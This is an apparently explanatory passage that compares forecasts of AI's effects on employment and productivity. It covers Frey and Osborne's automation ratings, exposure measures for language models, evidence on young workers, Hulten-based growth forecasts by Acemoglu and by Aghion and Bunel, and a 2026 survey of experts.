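An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, 2 gives 88 percent and −2 gives 12 percent. Frey and Osborne counted every job in an occupation at 70 percent or above as high risk. Those occupations accounted for 47 percent of American employment in 2010. Occupations with probabilities between 30 and 70 percent accounted for another 19 percent of employment, and those below 30 percent accounted for 33 percent.

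They tested the classifier a hundred times, each time training it on half of the 70 labels and having it predict the other half. Given one occupation labeled 1 and another labeled 0, it ranked the first higher about 89 percent of the time. The labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but they could still have been wrong, because the classifier learned only from the experts' opinions.

Some of the labels were doubtful. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, point out that accountants' tasks in O\*NET include interviewing employees and conferring with company officials, which computers in 2013 could not do. The experts also had to assume that data would be available, although gathering information is important in 12 of the 13 professional and technical occupations they labeled automatable.

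The classifier's estimates could also override the experts' labels. The experts had labeled waiters 0, meaning not automatable, but the classifier gave them a 94 percent probability of automation, so more than two million waiters count toward the 47 percent. Frey and Osborne intended the classifier to correct mistaken labels, but the experts were supposed to have labeled only the occupations they were surest about.

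The total also depends on the cutoff. Coelli and Borland calculate that 64 percent of employees would have been at high risk with a cutoff of 50 percent, and 31 percent with a cutoff of 90 percent.

Frey and Osborne described the high-risk occupations as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two." They wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, and they left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. Ten years later, in the Oxford Martin School's *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, they still described the 47 percent as jobs that could be automated "in principle."

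But they also suggested treating the probabilities as "a rough timeline," with the high-risk occupations likely to go "relatively soon." Because most occupations had probabilities near 0 or 1, they predicted two waves of automation with a plateau between them. These predictions do not follow from their method, because the classifier estimated how likely a job was to belong with those labeled 1, not when an employer would buy the machine to do it. Coelli and Borland think the clustering near 0 and 1 probably resulted from the formula and from the nearly even split between 1s and 0s.

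### From 47 percent to 9 percent

People with the same job title often do different work. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) tried to allow for this by using an international survey of what workers do on the job. They matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation to the American workers in the survey, without having experts rate the tasks again. They then estimated how those probabilities varied with workers' reported tasks, education, pay and other characteristics, which gave each worker a separate predicted probability.

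Only 9 percent of American workers had jobs with an estimated automation risk of 70 percent or higher. The average across 21 countries was also 9 percent, ranging from 6 percent in South Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria.

Arntz and colleagues explained the difference with examples from another survey. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of being automated, but only 24 percent of them did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a probability of 92 percent, but only 4 percent did theirs without either.

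The examples are persuasive, but they may not be the main reason for the lower figure. Coelli and Borland attribute most of the difference to the survey's coarse data, which sort workers into only 39 groups of occupations. Suppose a group contains two occupations of equal size, one with a 95 percent probability of automation and the other with 25 percent. Frey and Osborne count workers above 70 percent as high risk, so they would put half of this group in that category. If the survey data don't distinguish the two occupations, every worker gets the average, 60 percent, and nobody is counted as high risk.

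The 9 percent figure isn't independent of the 47 percent figure, since both start from the same 70 expert labels. If the experts were wrong about accountants, the mistake affects both estimates. The 9 percent figure also depends on human contact remaining hard to automate, which is less certain now that chatbots handle many customer questions. The difference between the two figures comes mostly from how jobs were counted, and neither is a good forecast.

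Arntz and colleagues did not treat even the 9 percent as expected job losses. They argued that firms adopt new technology slowly, that workers can switch to other tasks, and that technology creates new jobs, and concluded that automation was unlikely to destroy large numbers of jobs. This forecast relies on both of economists' usual expectations about adoption and displaced workers.

### What happened to the jobs at risk

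Coelli and Borland tested the ratings against employment in 701 US occupations between 2013 and 2018. They checked whether employment had grown more slowly in occupations with higher ratings, but did not expect the ratings to predict the number of jobs, which also depends on demand.

Employment grew slightly more slowly in the high-risk occupations, by about 7.4 percent over the five years compared with 10.9 percent in the others. Across the full range of probabilities, an occupation rated at zero would have grown by 13 percent and one rated at 100 percent by 6.4 percent. The relationship was statistically significant but explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth.

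An older method predicted job growth better than Frey and Osborne's risk ratings. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, meaning tasks that follow explicit rules. Economists have since sorted occupations into four groups by whether they are routine and whether they are manual. Between 2013 and 2018, routine office and sales jobs grew by only about 1 percent, while jobs in the other three groups grew by 11 to 12 percent. Once Coelli and Borland controlled for these groups, the ratings added nothing significant to the prediction. Frey and Osborne had classified 81 percent of routine office and sales employment as high risk, which probably explains most of the ratings' success.

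A 2022 article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics examined 27 occupations that widely cited books and papers had used as examples of jobs that robots and AI would take. Total employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, faster than the 6.6 percent growth in employment overall. Ten of the occupations had been largely unaffected by earlier kinds of computing, so any job losses in them would have pointed more clearly to robots and AI, but employment in those ten grew by 13.9 percent.

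The table shows some of these occupations alongside their 2013 ratings.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Change in jobs, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −51% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 94% | +14% |
| Fast food and counter workers | 92% | +30% |
| Retail salespeople | 92% | about 0% |
| Freight and stock movers | 85% | +27% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% | +9% |
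| Customer service representatives | 55% | +32% |
| Computer programmers | 48% | −41% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | +49% |
| Reporters and journalists | 11% | −28% |
| Lawyers | 4% | +9% |

The rating for telemarketers looks right, but the one for reporters was badly misleading. Newspapers had lost their advertising to the internet, which no rating of what machines can do would have captured. The number of human translators, by contrast, grew by half even though machine translation improved greatly.

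The Bureau of Labor Statistics article wrongly describes Frey and Osborne as forecasting a 47 percent fall in the total number of jobs over 20 years. Its history of declining occupations is still useful to anyone who expects such a fall. The number of jobs would have to shrink by about 27 percent a decade to fall that far. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 percent of occupations, with 9 percent of the jobs, shrank by at least 25 percent a decade.

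These audits are good evidence against the view, held by some in the early 2010s, that mass displacement had already begun. They are much weaker evidence about AI, since both end in 2018, before language models could do useful office work. The 27 occupations are also examples that other writers chose to illustrate an argument, and they cover only a fifth of US jobs.

### Artists, programmers and roofers

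Frey and Osborne gave fine artists, a group that includes illustrators, a 4.2 percent probability of computerization. They gave mathematicians 4.7 percent, writers 3.8 percent, photographers 2.1 percent, and multimedia artists and animators 1.5 percent. AI systems can now illustrate books, write stories and prove new theorems, so this part of the list was wrong as a ranking of what AI can do.

Frey and Osborne made this mistake even though they thought computers could already do almost any task, given enough data, except where one of their three bottlenecks applied. One bottleneck was creativity, where they thought the main obstacle was stating human values clearly enough to write them into a program. Image generators avoid this problem by learning from huge numbers of pictures that people have made, so nobody has to define what makes a picture good. Frey and Osborne had seen that learning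 from data could replace explicit rules in driving and legal research, but they did not extend the argument to art.

"The Future of Employment" came closer on software, though its text was a better forecast than its ratings. Frey and Osborne wrote that even the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable," and that programs trained on large databases of code would probably improve on human programmers. But their classifier gave applications developers only a 4.2 percent probability of computerisation, presumably because the job scores high on originality.

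The ratings were too high for manual work. Restaurant cooks got 96 percent, landscapers 95 percent, roofers 90 percent and construction laborers 88 percent. Robots still do little of this work because, as Frey and Osborne themselves argued, machines are bad at handling irregular objects in disorderly places. Yet Coelli and Borland found that occupations requiring more manual dexterity received higher probabilities on average. The experts' hand labels seem to be responsible. Of the 11 production, repair and driving jobs among the 70 they labeled, they gave a 0 only to plumbers.

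The theory was more accurate than the ratings derived from it. Between 2013 and 2018, the third of jobs that demanded the least perception and manipulation grew 6.3 percentage points less than the middle third, as the theory would predict. But the most demanding third did not grow faster than the middle third.

The ranking holds up best for clerical work. Frey and Osborne put data-entry keyers at 99 percent, bookkeeping clerks at 98 percent and paralegals at 94 percent, and language models can do a large part of all three jobs. They expected automation to affect mainly people with low pay and little education, but generative AI has so far been most capable at work done on a screen, much of which is done by graduates.

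It would be unfair to blame economics for this, because machine-learning researchers had helped choose the labels and few people in any field expected computers to draw well before they could clean a hotel room. In a reappraisal a decade later, Frey and Osborne recalled that they had firmly believed creative and social tasks would remain "safe havens" without major leaps in the technology. They still expected the bottlenecks they had identified to limit automation without major breakthroughs, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets say Oxford experts*.

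The Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* summarizes a prediction that creative workers may keep their jobs but face more competition and lower pay as AI makes it easier to produce content. A 2023 study by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou offers some early support. It found that after ChatGPT's release, freelance writers on a large online platform got about 2 percent fewer jobs and earned about 5 percent less than freelancers in less affected fields. The effect on salaried writers was probably smaller at first, because freelancers are easier to drop.

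### Exposure to language models

Frey and Osborne asked whether machines could take over a whole occupation. After ChatGPT appeared, researchers began asking how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up. The best-known ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, most of whom worked at OpenAI. Human raters and GPT-4 each judged the roughly 19,000 tasks in O\*NET's list. They rated a task as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality, and as indirectly exposed if this would require additional software built on the model.

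One of Eloundou and colleagues' measures of exposure counts a directly exposed task as 1 and an indirectly exposed task as one-half. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, with three directly exposed and four indirectly, its exposure is 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.4), or 0.5. Counting only the direct tasks gives 0.3, and counting all seven in full gives 0.7. The difference depends on software that mostly did not exist when the researchers rated the tasks. They estimated that about 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent had at least half.

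These ratings tend to be higher for better-paid jobs, the reverse of what Frey and Osborne found. They match the abilities of language models much better than Frey and Osborne's estimates do. But an exposure rating does not indicate whether employment will rise or fall.

Whether AI reduces employment in an occupation depends on how strongly sales respond to price. If a language model halves the time needed for half of an occupation's work, each unit of output requires 25 percent less labor. If the price also falls by 25 percent, the same exposure to AI reduces employment by 13 percent when the price elasticity of demand is 0.5 and raises it by 15 percent when the elasticity is 1.5.

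The effect on pay is just as hard to infer from a rating. In the 2025 paper *Expertise*, Autor and Neil Thompson argued that the effect depends on which tasks software takes over. If it removes the simple parts of a job, the remaining work requires more skill and fewer people can do it, so pay tends to rise while employment falls. Pay tends to fall and employment to rise if software removes the difficult parts, because more people can then do the job.

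Exposure ratings also go out of date quickly. Lee notes that the first language models mainly affected work with text, and the range of affected occupations has widened as models have learned to handle images, audio and longer sequences of tasks. An occupation may have received a low rating in 2023 only because the models available then could not yet do its tasks.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

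The clearest sign of an effect on employment comes from a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which used ADP payroll records to compare occupations with different exposure to AI. According to a summary by Karger and colleagues, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 13 percent in relative terms after generative AI came into wide use. Older workers were little affected, and wages in the exposed jobs rose.

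A relative decline in employment can be larger than the actual fall in jobs. If employment drops by 6 percent in exposed occupations and grows by 8 percent in the others, the relative decline is 13 percent (0.94 ÷ 1.08 = 0.87). Some of that decline may reflect hiring that shifted to other occupations.

The exposure ratings had identified roughly the right occupations. Software developers and customer service representatives were prominent among those where young people lost ground, although Frey and Osborne had given application developers a 4.2 percent probability of computerization. But forecasters could not have predicted from the ratings that the same occupation would become harder to enter at 22 without becoming harder to stay in at 45. A field study of customer support cited by Lee even suggested the opposite, because AI raised productivity mostly among less experienced workers. That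 should make beginners more attractive to hire, unless AI lets a company do without them.

The decline could have causes other than AI. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose steeply in 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared occupations within the same company, so a general hiring freeze at one employer could not produce the result. But a company that cut back on new software projects for other reasons might hire fewer junior programmers while still hiring young people for other work.

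Humlum and Vestergaard could test this more directly with Danish records, because they could see which employers had adopted AI. Karger and colleagues report that Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but that it was not strongly linked to whether a worker's own employer had adopted generative AI. If AI was replacing beginners at the companies that used it, the decline should have been larger at those companies.

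This is a serious problem for the simplest explanation of the American result, though it does not rule AI out. A company that hasn't adopted AI might lose customers to one that has, or hold off on hiring because its managers expect to need fewer people soon. Denmark also had no technology boom on the American scale, so the two countries' declines may have different causes. On present evidence, AI is a plausible contributor to the American decline, but its share is unknown.

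One reason for doubt is that even in mid-2026, by workers' own reports, AI saved only 2.2 percent of US work hours. But small savings can have a large effect on beginners. Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people, of whom 10,000 are aged 22 to 25. If AI saves 1.3 percent of the work and output stays the same, employers need 1,300 fewer people. If they dismiss nobody and hire fewer beginners instead, the number of young workers falls by 13 percent and the other 90,000 jobs are unaffected.

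Hunt and Hunt had expected robots to affect young job seekers in this way, and in Germany they did. The reverse happened with telephone operators in the 1920s and 1930s, when women who already held the jobs suffered lasting losses while younger women found other work. It is not yet clear whether today's graduates will also find other work. Studies of people who graduated in recessions suggest that a bad start usually lowers earnings for about ten years, but those graduates eventually got the jobs they had trained for.

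National data show much less change. In 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale and the Brookings Institution found that the mix of occupations, meaning the share of workers in each, had been broadly stable since ChatGPT's release. They found no clear break in trend among the jobs more exposed to AI.

The stable national mix of jobs does not contradict the finding about young workers. If people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations make up 2 percent of the workforce, a 13 percent decline in their employment would affect about a quarter of 1 percent of all workers. Normal changes in the economy would easily hide that. The stable mix is therefore good evidence against large-scale displacement by 2025 but weak evidence against displacement of beginners. The mix can also shift for reasons unrelated to AI, as it did when the pandemic moved workers out of restaurants and into warehouses.

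According to Karger and colleagues, Davis (2026) found that employment in the sectors most exposed to AI has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen. Higher interest rates and the end of the technology hiring boom could explain the weak employment. If weak demand were the whole explanation, though, wages should have come under pressure too.

Average wages can be misleading when the mix of workers changes. Suppose a firm has ten junior employees on $60,000 and ten senior ones on $120,000, so the average is $90,000. If five juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to $100,000 without anyone getting a raise. A sector that uses AI to avoid hiring beginners could therefore show falling employment and rising average pay. To rule out this effect, a researcher has to compare workers with similar experience.

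The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause of the earliest weakness in the exposed sectors. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and even in 2024 workers reported using generative AI for only about 4 percent of their hours. AI could account for more of the weakness since then, as the models have improved and more people have used them at work. Finding out would require American records linking when each employer adopted AI to whom it hired, like the Danish records Humlum and Vestergaard had.

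## AI's predicted effect on economic growth

Most forecasts of AI's effect on national output start from exposure ratings like these. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States by less than 1 percent over ten years. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel 2024) forecast a gain of almost 7 percent. Both papers used the same formula, so the whole difference comes from their inputs.

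### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose reviewing contracts takes up 2 percent of the economy's spending, and AI cuts the cost by 10 percent. That frees 0.2 percent of the country's resources to produce something else, so TFP rises by about 0.2 percent. In general,

TFP gain ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving there

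To apply this to AI, economists split each of the two numbers into two more:

TFP gain ≈ (share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those where AI pays) × (saving in labor cost × labor's share of total cost)

They need the last term because halving the labor in a task does not halve the cost of the buildings and equipment.

The approximation works for small changes in an economy with competitive markets. It can fail badly for large ones, because spending shifts as costs change. Suppose a task accounts for 10 percent of all costs and AI makes it free. If every product needs that task in fixed proportion to other tasks, output can rise by only about 11 percent, because people still have to do the other 90 percent of the work. But economists often measure large savings in logarithms, which makes the saving on a free task infinite, so the approximation would give an infinite gain. If buyers can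 easily switch to whatever AI has made cheap, the affected share of spending grows and the approximation underestimates the gain. The approximation also leaves out new products and any effect of AI on the pace of research.

This is a minor source of error in most current forecasts. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a research institute at the AI company Anthropic, calculates the TFP gain in one scenario for 2030 as 3.2 percent with the formula and 2.9 percent with the exact solution.

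### Acemoglu's inputs and Aghion and Bunel's

The figures in the table come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison in which readers can change the inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
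| Saving in labor cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of cost in exposed tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 10 |

Multiplying exposure, the share of profitable tasks, the saving and the labor share gives a ten-year gain of 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066 for Acemoglu and 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068 for Aghion and Bunel. If we replace Acemoglu's inputs with Aghion and Bunel's one at a time, the higher exposure raises the annual gain from 0.07 to 0.20 percentage points, the higher share of profitable tasks raises it to 0.43, the larger saving raises it to 0.64, and the higher labor share raises it to 0.68.

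Aghion and Bunel's largest change, raising Acemoglu's figure for exposure to AI from 20 percent to 60 percent, is also the hardest to defend. The 20 percent comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated individual tasks. Another study that rated tasks put exposure in rich countries at 18.5 percent. The 60 percent comes from a study that rated the abilities each occupation requires. A job can depend heavily on abilities that AI has, such as reading and writing, even if AI can't do most of its tasks. Aghion and Bunel also treated a share of tasks as if it were a share of GDP.

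Aghion and Bunel's second change is an improvement. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated how often American firms would save money by using it at current prices. Acemoglu applied that share to the whole decade, as if AI would not get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall 22 percent a year. At that rate, the study projects that about half of the tasks would be profitable to automate within ten years, rising to about 80 percent if costs fell 50 percent a year.

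The estimates of savings come from a handful of experiments. Acemoglu averaged a 40 percent gain in professional writing and a 14 percent gain in customer support. He left out a study in which programmers finished a task 55.8 percent faster, because the task was so narrowly defined. Aghion and Bunel included that study. They also used 25 percent instead of 14 for customer support, because the gain there grew after the first month.

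Both averages mix two measures. The 40 percent was a reduction in time, equivalent to 67 percent more output per hour, while the 14 percent was an increase in output per hour. Putting both on a logarithmic scale raises Acemoglu's average from 0.27 to 0.32 and the ten-year gain from 0.66 to 0.79 percent, a small correction compared with the others. Acemoglu thought even 0.66 percent was too high because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and lowered the forecast to 0.53 percent.

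Aghion and Bunel forecast that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to growth, a range with Acemoglu's estimate at the bottom. Their second forecast, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, assumes that AI will raise labor productivity growth as much as computers did in the United States after 1995 or electricity did in Europe in the 1920s. By their figures, US labor productivity growth rose from 1.4 percent a year to 2.2 percent during the computer boom, then fell to 1.0 percent.

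### The institutional forecasts on one scale

Some other institutions forecast TFP and others forecast labor productivity, which rises by more because companies invest more when they become more productive. If capital grows in step with output and labor earns 60 percent of income, each point of TFP growth adds about 1.7 points (1 ÷ 0.6) to labor productivity growth. The table uses this conversion for forecasts that cover only TFP.

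The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has made two forecasts. The first is in *Miracle or Myth*, a 2024 paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) updated it for the G7 countries. Karger and colleagues report the figures from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Korinek and colleagues report Goldman Sachs's 2023 forecast.

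| Forecast | As published | Labor productivity growth, points a year | Labor productivity after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% on TFP over ten years | 0.11 | +1.1% |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% on productivity and GDP by 2035 | 0.15 | +1.5% |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 points a year on TFP | 0.4–0.9 | +4 to 9% |
| OECD, 2025, for the US and UK | 0.4–1.3 points a year on labor productivity | 0.4–1.3 | +4 to 14% |
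| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points a year on TFP | 1.1 | +12% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | About 1.5 points a year on labor productivity | 1.5 | +16% |

The highest forecast is about 14 times the lowest. If labor productivity would otherwise grow 1.5 percent a year, Goldman Sachs's forecast implies 3 percent, about the rate at the height of the computer boom. Acemoglu's implies 1.6 percent, a change too small to notice in the national accounts. Goldman Sachs's ten-year forecast period begins once AI is in wide use, so its forecast could look wrong for some time and still come true.

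The estimates in the OECD's update depend heavily on how quickly AI is adopted. For the United States, the estimate with fast adoption is more than three times the estimate with slow adoption. For Italy and Japan, which have smaller finance and technology sectors and less widespread adoption, the range is only 0.2 to 0.8 points.

### Capabilities fixed at the date of writing

The economist Tom Cunningham objects that many such forecasts treat AI as a one-time shock, with its capabilities fixed near the date of writing. Acemoglu's forecast fits this description well. Its exposure ratings date from 2023, its profitability figure uses prices from that time, and its estimates of savings come from experiments with early language models. Aghion and Bunel allowed for falling prices but kept exposure and savings constant. The OECD varied the speed of adoption but relied on existing estimates of how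 much AI improves performance.

Economists can reasonably treat a given technology as a one-time shock, because growth rises until all companies have adopted it and then returns to its old rate, as Aghion and Bunel say. But each new generation of models could bring another shock. Repeating a small shock would not change the forecast much, since four gains the size of the one Acemoglu predicts would raise TFP by 2.7 percent over a decade, or 0.26 points a year, less than half of Aghion and Bunel's figure. A bigger problem for the forecasts is that later shocks should be larger, because a better model can do more tasks and save more on each. Oliner and Sichel's 1994 estimate for computers went out of date in a similar way, because its inputs changed.

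Karger and colleagues found that the experts they surveyed disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. This is evidence against another of Cunningham's claims, that economists and technologists disagree about AI's effects mainly because they expect different rates of technical progress. But because the finding is about why experts disagree, it does not justify holding AI capabilities constant in a ten-year forecast.

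### The formula with newer inputs

Two of Acemoglu's inputs, the price of AI and the exposure of tasks to it, are clearly out of date because models have improved. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites an estimate that better algorithms triple models' efficiency every year. At that rate, work that took $1 of computing in 2024 would take about 11 cents' worth in 2026. An estimate of computer vision's profitability at older prices is therefore a poor guide to how many tasks firms will hand to AI. The exposure estimate is out of date because models now complete much longer software tasks than they could in 2023.

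The cost saving per task has changed less. Korinek and colleagues used recent field trials and the experience of leading firms to put it at 26 to 36 percent in mid-2026 (0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms). A separate estimate, based on people's conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, is about 80 percent. Korinek and colleagues used a much lower number because they wanted to count the full cost of completing a task.

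The next table is an illustration of how the result responds to newer inputs. It keeps Acemoglu's labor share of 53.5 percent throughout.

| Input | Acemoglu | Low update | Middle update | High update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Cost saving, in logarithms | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 12.8% |
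| TFP gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 1.28 |

The low update leaves exposure unchanged and combines Aghion and Bunel's 50 percent with a saving from the middle of the mid-2026 range. The middle and high updates take their exposure and savings from Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030. The middle result is more than five times Acemoglu's and about half of Aghion and Bunel's. Cunningham's objection applies even to the high update, because it holds AI's capabilities at an assumed 2030 level for the rest of the decade.

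Acemoglu's forecast now looks too low. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people used it for about 10 percent of the work within those tasks. With their labor share of 60 percent, that implies a gain in total factor productivity of 0.25 to 0.38 percent, roughly 40 to 60 percent of what Acemoglu expected over ten years. The calculation is rough because the 10 percent is a judgment based on surveys of firms. But Acemoglu's forecast would be right only if the use of AI leveled off soon.

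### Data centers and share prices

So far AI has affected the American economy mostly through spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the data-center boom. He found that by the third quarter of 2026, the boom had raised the level of GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

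The effect is small because the United States imports most of the equipment. Spending on data centers and the computers inside them exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but imports accounted for about 1 percentage point of that. A company's purchase of a $30,000 chip from Taiwan adds $30,000 to investment and subtracts $30,000 as an import, so the purchase adds nothing to American GDP.

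The stock market had about as large an effect, because people with more wealth spend more. Seven companies involved in the boom account for around two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Construction and share prices together had raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman calculated that if both booms ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. He stressed that these figures come from a single model.

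A year earlier, another of Furman's calculations had led many people to think that the economy was growing only because of AI. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his finding that growth in early 2025 falls almost to zero when information technology investment is left out. But leaving out the investment without also leaving out the imports that went into it makes the rest of the economy look weaker than it was. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise found that AI investment in the first three quarters of 2025 added much more to demand than to GDP growth.

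None of these figures tests the forecasts of Acemoglu or Aghion and Bunel. Building a data center raises GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Furman left productivity gains out of his estimates and described the signs of them as "debatable and not large".

### Productivity since 2019

Furman calculated that US labor productivity grew 2.1 percent a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. He thought AI might have contributed about half a percentage point in total over that period, or less than 0.1 points a year. Still, he expected growth to settle at around 2.5 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent, and dismissed the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

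Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told the same reporter that the growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP. By his calculations, TFP fell in 2026 as labor productivity slowed. Carollo and colleagues concluded that AI had so far had little effect on national productivity, and that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI spread.

Furman's figure of half a percentage point is also well below the gain we would expect from workers' reports. In mid-2026, workers reported that AI saved 2.2 percent of all work hours, which would make labor productivity about 2.2 percent higher if they had turned all of that time into extra output. But some of the saved time probably went into breaks or better work that doesn't show up in the statistics, and some workers may have overestimated their savings.

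A half-point gain in labor productivity would be nearly half of the 1.1 percent that Acemoglu's forecast implies over ten years, but only about a twentieth of the 12 percent that Aghion and Bunel's forecast implies. This favors Acemoglu's forecast only if the gains arrive evenly. If adoption follows an S-curve, or companies are still in the early part of a J-curve, we should expect a small effect in the first few years under either forecast.

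In Korinek and colleagues' modest, middle and extreme scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 and 32 percent higher, respectively, than it would be without AI. All three scenarios start from the same level of AI use in mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027, so data up to late 2026 cannot distinguish between them.

Ordinary variation in growth makes the forecasts even harder to test. If annual productivity growth typically differs from its trend by 1.2 percentage points, the average over three years will typically be off by about 0.7 points, and the average over ten years by about 0.4. Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's differ by about 1 point a year on labor productivity growth, a gap that would probably be clear after ten years but could easily be missed after three. Data revisions add to the difficulty, as they did in the 1990s, and even a clear change in growth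 would not prove that AI caused it.

### The bet between Gordon and Brynjolfsson

Robert Gordon, who had doubted the computer boom of the 1990s, has a public bet with Erik Brynjolfsson about productivity in the 2020s. Brynjolfsson wins if US private nonfarm business productivity grows by an average of more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. He expected AI and other digital technologies to raise growth once companies had reorganized around them, while Gordon expected the slow growth of the 2010s to continue.

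Brynjolfsson is ahead in his bet with Gordon. If Furman's 2.1 percent is close to productivity growth on the bet's exact measure and dates, Gordon needs growth to average less than about 1.3 percent a year until the end of 2029 to win. That could happen, since professional forecasters' median prediction in early 2023 was 1.3 percent, and Mihov's figures suggest that growth has already slowed.

The bet does not depend on why productivity grows. The pandemic pushed average productivity up in 2020, when many low-paid service workers lost their jobs, and much of the later growth came before companies used generative AI widely. Without the half a percentage point that Furman credits to AI, average growth would still have been about 2.0 percent a year, enough to keep Brynjolfsson ahead.

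## Economists' AI forecasts compared with those of other experts

Economists made almost all of the growth forecasts above, so those forecasts cannot show whether economists expect less from AI than other people do. In the survey that also covered AI-assisted work hours, Karger and colleagues asked the same questions of economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, the general public and "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments on world events.

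### The 2026 survey

The final sample had 69 economists, 38 superforecasters, 401 members of the public and 52 AI experts, of whom 27 worked at AI companies and 25 in policy research. Participants spent eight hours on average answering, and only 147 of the 4,866 economists and AI experts invited (about 3 percent) finished. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less published than those invited, and only two came from a list of well-known economists such as Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, but this cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as interest in AI.

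Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, including the work of every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerk. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents had to judge for themselves how widely companies would use AI in each scenario.

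On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6 percent chance, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. The table shows each group's average probability of rapid progress and its median forecasts.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
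| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The economists' overall growth forecast is modest but higher than most official and commercial ones. Eight of the nine forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with put growth at 1.9 to 2.1 percent in the late 2020s, and the two that extend to the late 2040s put growth in that period at 1.3 and 1.6 percent. The economists were also very unsure about rapid progress, and their typical 80 percent range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1 to 7 percent.

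### Unlikely progress or small effects

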